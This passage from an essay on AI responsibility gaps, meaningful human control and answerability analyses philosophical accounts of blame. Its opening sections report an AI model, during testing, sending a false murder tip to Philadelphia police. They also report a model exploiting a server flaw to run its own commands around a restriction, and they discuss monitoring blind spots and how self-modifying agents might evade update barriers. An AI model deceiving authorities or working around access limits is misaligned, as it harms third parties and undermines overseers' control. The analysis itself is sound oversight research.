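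Baum and colleagues' list of failures fits the case quite well. The instructions had a gap, which is a failure of specification. There may also have been a failure of translation or compliance, because a person told to submit nothing destructive would probably realise that this ruled out lying to murder detectives. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model failed to track a relevant fact, because it did not respond to the difference between a practice form and a real one.

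Hu and colleagues' calculation would add little here. The tip would not have been sent without internet access, and probably not under stricter instructions, but Anthropic decided both, so it would get nearly all the responsibility. It would be more useful to know how the company divided these decisions among its staff, and investigators would have to list teams or managers as separate parties to find out.

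### Eighty-one days

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Most of that time passed before the company knew about the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Press reports say the company told the police nine days later, on October 7. Anthropic gives the date as October 8 and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete.

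A rule requiring companies to report such incidents within a day of finding them would therefore have cut the delay from 81 days to 73. To cut it much further, someone would have had to read the logs in July.

The tip could have gone unnoticed because the model did roughly what Anthropic had asked, using access the company had given it, and nothing crashed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, but the tip involved neither. The company also ran automated searches of its test transcripts for such escapes, but these covered unreleased models, and Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. This suggests that people were looking for agents that broke through barriers, and could miss one that did harm where there was no barrier.

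The Philadelphia police had the other chance to find the tip, but their site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. This prevented harm to the case but also meant that nobody complained. Even a detective who read the tip would have had little reason to suspect Anthropic, because it looked like an anonymous message from a local witness. If the company's agents had to identify themselves and give an address for complaints on every form they submitted, the police could have contacted Anthropic the next morning.

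Since then, Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it is confident in its monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that its new tools blocked all the cases in the October report when the company tried them. That is a reasonable start, but tools that catch known cases may miss new kinds of cases.

Responsibility was fairly easy to trace in Philadelphia once someone looked, because one company had made the model, set the task, provided the access and kept the logs, and it chose to publish what it found. Suppose instead that a small marketing firm had run the same model through another company's browser tool, and that the tool's maker deleted its logs after 30 days. The logs would have been gone by the time anyone became suspicious in September, leaving the police with only an anonymous lie.

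Even in this favourable case, the public depends heavily on Anthropic's own account of its instructions and logs. Bot Mutiny notes that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but thought it showed the need for independent verification. An outside auditor with access to the logs could check how many similar forms the model had submitted and whether the company had found them all.

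### Agents that change themselves

The logs in Philadelphia recorded what a particular model did on a particular night. They would be a poorer guide to an agent that had since rewritten itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubted in 2021 that learning systems that can reprogram themselves could meet the tracking condition. Their worry can take this form:

1. A system meets the condition only if someone can show that it responds to the relevant human reasons.
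2. A test shows how the system responds at the time of the test.
3. If the system later changes itself in ways that affect its responses, the old test no longer shows how it responds.
4. Therefore, unless someone limits the changes or tests the system again, nobody can show that it still meets the condition.

The argument doesn't show that such a system will stop responding to human reasons. The system might even get better at responding to them, but nobody would be justified in claiming that it had.

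How serious this is depends on what changes. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a false note such as "the group leader prefers not to meet students" could change an agent's behaviour for months, but the group leader can read the notes and delete that one. When an agent adds a new tool, developers can test how the addition changes each party's contribution to possible harms before letting it operate with the others, as Hu and colleagues advise. An agent that retrains its own model is much harder to check, because the change is spread over a huge quantity of numbers that nobody can read like a note.

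An agent may also change faster than people can test it. If a full test takes two days and the agent changes itself every day, it will have changed again before the results arrive. The obvious remedy is to make each change wait for approval. The tracking condition applies to the whole socio-technical system, so a system with a self-modifying agent could meet it, provided that people test each new version and can reject it. They would lose some of the speed that made self-modification attractive.

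This remedy requires a barrier that the agent can't get around or rewrite. In one of the other cases in Anthropic's October report, as Bot Mutiny describes, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's server, so it found a flaw in another program there and used the flaw to run its own commands. The model wasn't rewriting itself, and Anthropic considers such cases much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. But an agent that works around a restriction to finish an analysis might also work around one that delays its next update.

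Training the agent to respect the barrier helps, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't yet enough by itself. The people who approve updates therefore need controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as keeping the approved version on a machine the agent can't access. They also need a way to return to that version if a later one goes wrong.

A manager who lets an agent change itself without any of this is responsible for that decision, like the commander with the unpredictable weapon. The people the agent harms then have someone to question, but being responsible doesn't give her control over the agent. Her responsibility is less clear if she approved only small changes, each of which passed its test, and over a year the agent drifted into something she would never have approved at the start. To catch that drift, she would have to compare each new version with the first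 one as well as the previous one.

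## Does a complete map make anyone responsible?

A manager can be responsible for letting an AI agent change itself even if she no longer controls what it does. The reverse also happens, because people can influence a system without being responsible for the harm it causes. Someone with a complete actor map might overlook this and argue as follows:

1. This actor's reasons influenced what the system did.
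2. What the system did was harmful.
3. Therefore, this actor is responsible for the harm.

A person whose reasons influence a system isn't necessarily responsible for the harm that results. In the invented hospital, a patient who complains may get a radiologist to look at her X-ray sooner, so that someone else's cancer goes undetected for another day. Her reasons changed the queue and the result was harmful, but nobody would blame her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci avoid equating influence with blame by attributing only prima facie culpability to Uber and Arizona's authorities for the Tempe crash. Critics give several reasons to doubt that a map can establish even prima facie culpability.

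### What blame requires

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) hold that someone is to blame for a harm only if she can respond to moral reasons, she caused the harm, and she knew or should have known that she was doing wrong. Even then, she may have a defence. A weightier obligation can justify what she did, as when her mother needs urgent care and she breaks a promise to help a friend move. Dizziness, coercion or innocent ignorance can excuse her, and a young child is exempt altogether.

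In a case Kozlovski discusses, an executive named Herbert has the final say over a company's hiring and rejects an applicant named April on the recommendation of the company's software. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert justifiably believes that it has no such bias. Kozlovski reports an argument that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, because he was in no position to know that he was discriminating. A map would still make him look blameworthy, because it would show that he had full authority and a direct channel to the outcome.

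Cases like this are why meaningful human control also needs the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want it to prevent both scapegoating and impunity, which arises when nobody has all the capacities that blame requires. They describe managers and designers who have the technical ability to prevent crashes but not the moral motivation, and drivers who have the motivation but not the skills. This is an odd example of impunity, since people are usually blamed for not caring about safety. It works better if the managers believe, through no fault of their own, that safety is somebody else's job.

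When one person on the map has an excuse, it is often worth looking at someone else. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish a system's operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, safety officers and regulators. In their example, a machine at an industrial plant injures a worker because the safety officers and managers failed to put a safety measure in place. The operators have an excuse, because the safety measure wasn't their job, but the officers and managers are indirectly to blame. In Herbert's case, an investigator would turn to whoever accredited the software. If they never checked how it treated applicants of different ethnicities, they are probably to blame. If they ran every reasonable test and still missed the bias, the investigator may find no one to blame.

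### Too many names

A longer list of names might also make things worse. If 20 people appear on the map of a crash, each may feel only one-twentieth responsible, and a company may hope that nobody notices its name among the others.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that involving more people reduces each person's responsibility. He quotes the philosopher Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not to be cut up "like a pie". Suppose Carol designs the software for Dan's self-driving car. The software speeds up the car when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

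Kiener objects to dividing responsibility for the crash between Carol and Dan, because partly causing an outcome is different from causing part of it. If two assassins shoot a man and it takes both bullets to kill him, each partly causes the whole death and is responsible for all of it.

The size of someone's contribution may still affect how responsible they are, but philosophers disagree about the direction of the effect. Compare these assassins with two others whose bullets would each have been enough to kill the man. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each of the second pair contributes more than each of the first. If it means making a difference, each contributes less, because the man would have died without that assassin's shot. Hu and colleagues assume the difference-making view in the causal shares they proposed for AI agents.

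Kiener avoids this dispute by asking who must answer for a harm instead of how much blame each person deserves. A person either owes an answer or doesn't. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty and be the sensible person to ask first, but a tester who contributed very little still owes an answer.

This is a good reply to the claim that each person owes less, but people don't always meet their obligations. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible people is a practical challenge. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, think it is manageable because institutions only have to decide the order in which to demand answers from people who already owe them. Robodebt suggests that this can be very hard, since the corruption findings came nearly three years after the royal commission's report. A map would be more useful if it recorded who must answer first for each decision.

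Powerful companies might benefit most from the confusion. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss an expert committee's 2019 warning that technology companies could profit from AI without bearing its burdens. They reply that there is no such loophole, because people who set up a machine to do wrong so that they can escape blame are indirectly to blame for what it does.

People who plan to escape blame are still to blame, and so is a company that carefully avoids learning about its product's faults, since it should have known. But this does little for victims if they can't prove it and the company holds the records. The company may also draw the map, and it could give every user a detailed row and its own managers a single vague one. An outsider with access to the company's contracts and emails should therefore check the map.

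### Simpson and Müller on tolerable risk

Some philosophers think we should accept that nobody will be to blame for certain harms. On a simple utilitarian view, if AI reduces the total number of deaths, gaps in responsibility don't matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this ignores people's rights and how fairly the risks are distributed.

As they recount it, a 2016 paper by the philosophers Simpson and Müller takes these concerns seriously. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

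1. Society must reduce the total risk from a technology and also minimise the risk to each person involved.
2. Suppose a technology meets both obligations, and society sets the tolerance for failure as low as is technologically feasible.
3. Some accidents will still happen, and nobody will be culpable for them.
4. Since society has respected every relevant demand of safety and justice, this gap in culpability is not a moral problem.

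Bridges and buildings already work this way. They occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we don't stop building them.

The second obligation in the first premise makes a difference. Suppose ordinary cars kill 100 people a year in a city, 10 of them cyclists, while automated cars would kill 50, 40 of them cyclists. The simple utilitarian would welcome the automated cars. Simpson and Müller could object because the cars would make cycling four times as deadly.

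Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable, but they call this argument "close to question-begging" because it assumes that we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges, which is what lawyers are debating. They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo's point that traditional assumptions about intention and foreseeability may not apply when a system behaves in unexpected ways. It is also hard to say that a designer has exclusive control over a product when users and programmers elsewhere keep influencing what it does. And designers may not know that their system treats some people unfairly, in which case they can't know whether it meets the standard.

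They also worry about who would set the tolerance. "As low as technologically feasible" sounds like a standard for engineers to judge, and they might honestly believe they had done everything anyone could expect when a well-informed outsider would disagree. Courts once relied heavily on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor had been negligent, but they have tended to move away from this, partly because the profession's view may reflect its own interests. A standard based on what is feasible today also gives engineers little reason to look for something better.

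*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) makes a similar objection about medicine. Diagnostic software that is right 97.5 percent of the time may meet the normal standard of care, but concluding that its errors therefore wrong nobody assumes that this standard is good enough.

These replies succeed against anyone who thinks that existing standards settle the matter. They don't refute Simpson and Müller's conditional claim that if society has set a fair standard and everyone has met it, the remaining gaps in blame are acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci seem to accept that claim, but they dispute whether we have such a standard and who should choose it. An actor map can show who chose the tolerance, whose evidence they used, and who bears the risk, though it can't supply the standard. In the cycling example, it would show whether anyone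 had consulted cyclists.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that people who worry about responsibility gaps should explain when the gaps occur and why they are a concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a reason for concern, predicting that the gaps will lead to less care and less compensation, but their paper doesn't measure either effect.

### Is the idea of a gap coherent?

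Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps can't exist. They define a gap as a situation in which an artificial agent, meaning an autonomous machine or an organisation, did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. Their argument is short:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
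3. Therefore, if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
4. Therefore, blame can't be both fitting and impossible to attribute, as the definition requires.

They suspect that people believe in responsibility gaps because they imagine a human in the machine's place. If a soldier had killed those civilians, we would charge him with a war crime, so it seems that someone must be to blame when a weapon does it. But a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a small child. When a toddler breaks a vase and no adult was careless, we don't think someone must be to blame.

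The argument works against their definition, but one can define a gap without saying that blame is fitting. If a machine causes a serious harm and nobody meets the conditions for blame, the victims may have no one to hold responsible. That is not contradictory, and it may still be bad for them. The argument also concerns only blame, but a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis, or a manager may not know her duties, whether or not anyone is to blame.

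In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed. He thinks the distinction would give better guidance for assigning blame and for designing and overseeing machines and organisations.

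The second concept is closely related to the "control gap", which Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, had already proposed as the real problem behind talk of responsibility gaps. Their 2024 paper says that a machine, organisation or person has a control gap if its actual causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". "Emulate" covers machines that can't respond to moral reasons but can behave as if they did.

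Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use risk to decide how much control is enough. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk, while a sober and careful driver who hits someone because the sun is in her eyes has no such gap, however terrible the accident. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some flaws as part of being human. Enablers have a duty to make sure that a machine meets the standard for its type before anyone is hurt. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control among the ways to close a control gap.

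An actor map helps with some of these problems more than others, as the invented hospital shows:

| Problem | Example | What a map can do | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic responsibility gap | Someone raised the threshold for a flag and the software missed a cancer, but nobody knows who did it | Narrow the search to those with access to the setting | Dated records, and evidence of what that person knew |
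| Control misalignment | The ethics committee has a policy on bedside patients but no way to apply it | Reveal the missing channel | Someone with the authority to create one |
| Control gap | The software misses far too many cancers in bedside patients | Show who has a duty to improve it | Tests, and a decision about how many misses are too many |

The last row gives the most important limitation. A ministry could draw a flawless map of an autonomous weapon, with a trained and willing person in every role, and the weapon could still kill far too many civilians. Everyone would know whom to question, but the weapon should never have been deployed.

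### Taking responsibility

If nobody is to blame, perhaps someone can still take responsibility. Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. The hospital's software, which is more accurate than he is and was right when their assessments differed in the past, classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the software, he would have acted on his own correct judgement.

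Lang and colleagues think this case contains real gaps. Tracing the causes back to the radiologist or the programmers doesn't fill them, because many people contributed and causing a harm isn't enough for moral responsibility. Those involved should instead voluntarily take on responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for, and share it out:

- The hospital and its clinicians should explain the software's recommendations to patients as well as they can, and make amends after a harm.
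- The developers and their companies should anticipate errors and work to prevent the same ones from happening again.

The radiologist might tell the family that he relied on a tool that rarely makes mistakes, that doing so caused grave harm, and that he is sorry he failed in his duty to protect the patient's health. The hospital might cover some of the family's losses, even if it doesn't consider the error malpractice.

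Lang and colleagues argue that refusing to do this would be wrong, although doing it normally sounds like more than duty requires. They borrow Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", where the only alternative to an especially praiseworthy act is one that is wrong but blameless. Refusing would be wrong because everyone involved chose to build or use software they knew nobody could fully explain. This may seem unfair to the radiologist, who trusted the more accurate tool, as they arguably should have, and now has to bear the consequences. Lang and colleagues accept that such situations are harsh, and reply that sharing the responsibility keeps any one person from carrying all of it.

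The proposal is humane, but it leaves unclear what the family is entitled to. If taking responsibility is voluntary, the family depends on the goodwill of people whose lawyers may tell them to say nothing. If it is obligatory because those people knowingly accepted the risk, they seem to be responsible for that choice in the ordinary way. Lang and colleagues propose their solution only for medicine and leave open whether it would work elsewhere.

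### Answering for harm without fault

Kiener's alternative is that people can owe an answer whether or not they are at fault or feel generous. He calls this strict moral answerability. It is enough that a person:

1. caused the harm, or contributed to causing it, and
2. had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver, through bad luck, runs over a child. He isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. According to Kiener, the child's parents have a right to ask him what happened and whether he took care. His answer can be short. He might say he did his best and the accident was beyond his control, and acknowledge his part in it.

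Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but can't, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, the driver's obligation to guard against accidents still matters after he has failed to prevent one. Answering to the parents is part of the next best thing, and refusing would add disrespect to their loss. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not a conclusive proof.

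David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that the driver has nothing to reconsider. He adds that nobody can respond to a reason without an opportunity to do so, and that the driver had none when the child ran out. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, because checking his brakes and watching his speed were already responses to the reasons against hitting someone. Baum and colleagues adopt this reply.

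Under strict answerability, someone has to give an answer even if she took due care, but showing that she did protects her from blame. This differs from strict liability in law, under which a court can punish someone or make her pay even if she took every precaution.

On this view, the radiologist owes the family an explanation whether or not he volunteers, because he contributed to the missed diagnosis and had a duty to guard against it. The family's claim is therefore firmer than under Lang and colleagues' proposal, but narrower, since they can demand an explanation but not necessarily compensation or better software. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. A hospital could sensibly combine the two approaches by treating the explanation as an obligation and encouraging staff and suppliers to do more.

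Neither approach requires that the system tracked anyone's reasons. Meaningful human control still seems necessary, because it was supposed to do more than ensure that someone owes an explanation. The lorry driver can answer to the parents after the accident, but they would much rather he had been able to stop.

Strict answerability needs a slightly different map, because having a control role isn't enough to make someone strictly answerable. In another of Kiener's examples, a glitch in Dan's settings makes a car speed up and crash. If it hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Carol doesn't have to answer for the crash, because her system didn't cause it. But she should repair the fault before the next trip, and a map drawn only to show who caused the crash might not include her.

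### What a map does for each form of responsibility

Suppose the invented hospital's software put a bedside patient's X-ray at the back of the queue, and her cancer spread.

When investigators are assessing culpability, a map mainly helps by identifying more people to question. It would lead them beyond the radiologist to the head of radiology, who chose the threshold, and the managers who allowed four minutes for each X-ray, but it can't show that any of them was at fault. A map drawn before the harm is much better evidence than one drawn afterwards, because it also records what people knew at the time. If it noted that the head of radiology had no figures on missed cancers, and she had read it, she couldn't later claim that she was unaware of that gap.

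The patient may care less about blame than about why she had to wait. Giving her that explanation is a matter of moral accountability, and a map can help her doctor say more than "the computer ranked it that way". The doctor could explain who set the threshold and why bedside X-rays had no separate rule, but would still need some understanding of the software to explain the low score. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the doctor must also be motivated to explain, and a map can't provide that motivation.

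If the hospital is public, it also owes an account to a wider forum, such as a parliamentary committee. A map helps the committee call the right witnesses, but only if the committee can see the map and compel the witnesses to attend. The map may also show, before anything goes wrong, that only a contractor could explain how the queue works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think public officials themselves should remain able to explain what their institution does. On that view, the hospital would then have to train its own staff or choose simpler software.

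A map can help most with active responsibility, because people can use it in time to prevent harm. The ethics committee could see from it that its policy reached nobody, and the head of radiology could see that fixing this was her job. But knowing about a duty doesn't make anyone care about it. The officials who left the legal warning out of the Robodebt proposal, for example, presumably knew what their jobs were. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations that design and use AI to build a culture like aviation's culture of safety or medicine's culture of care, which took years to develop.
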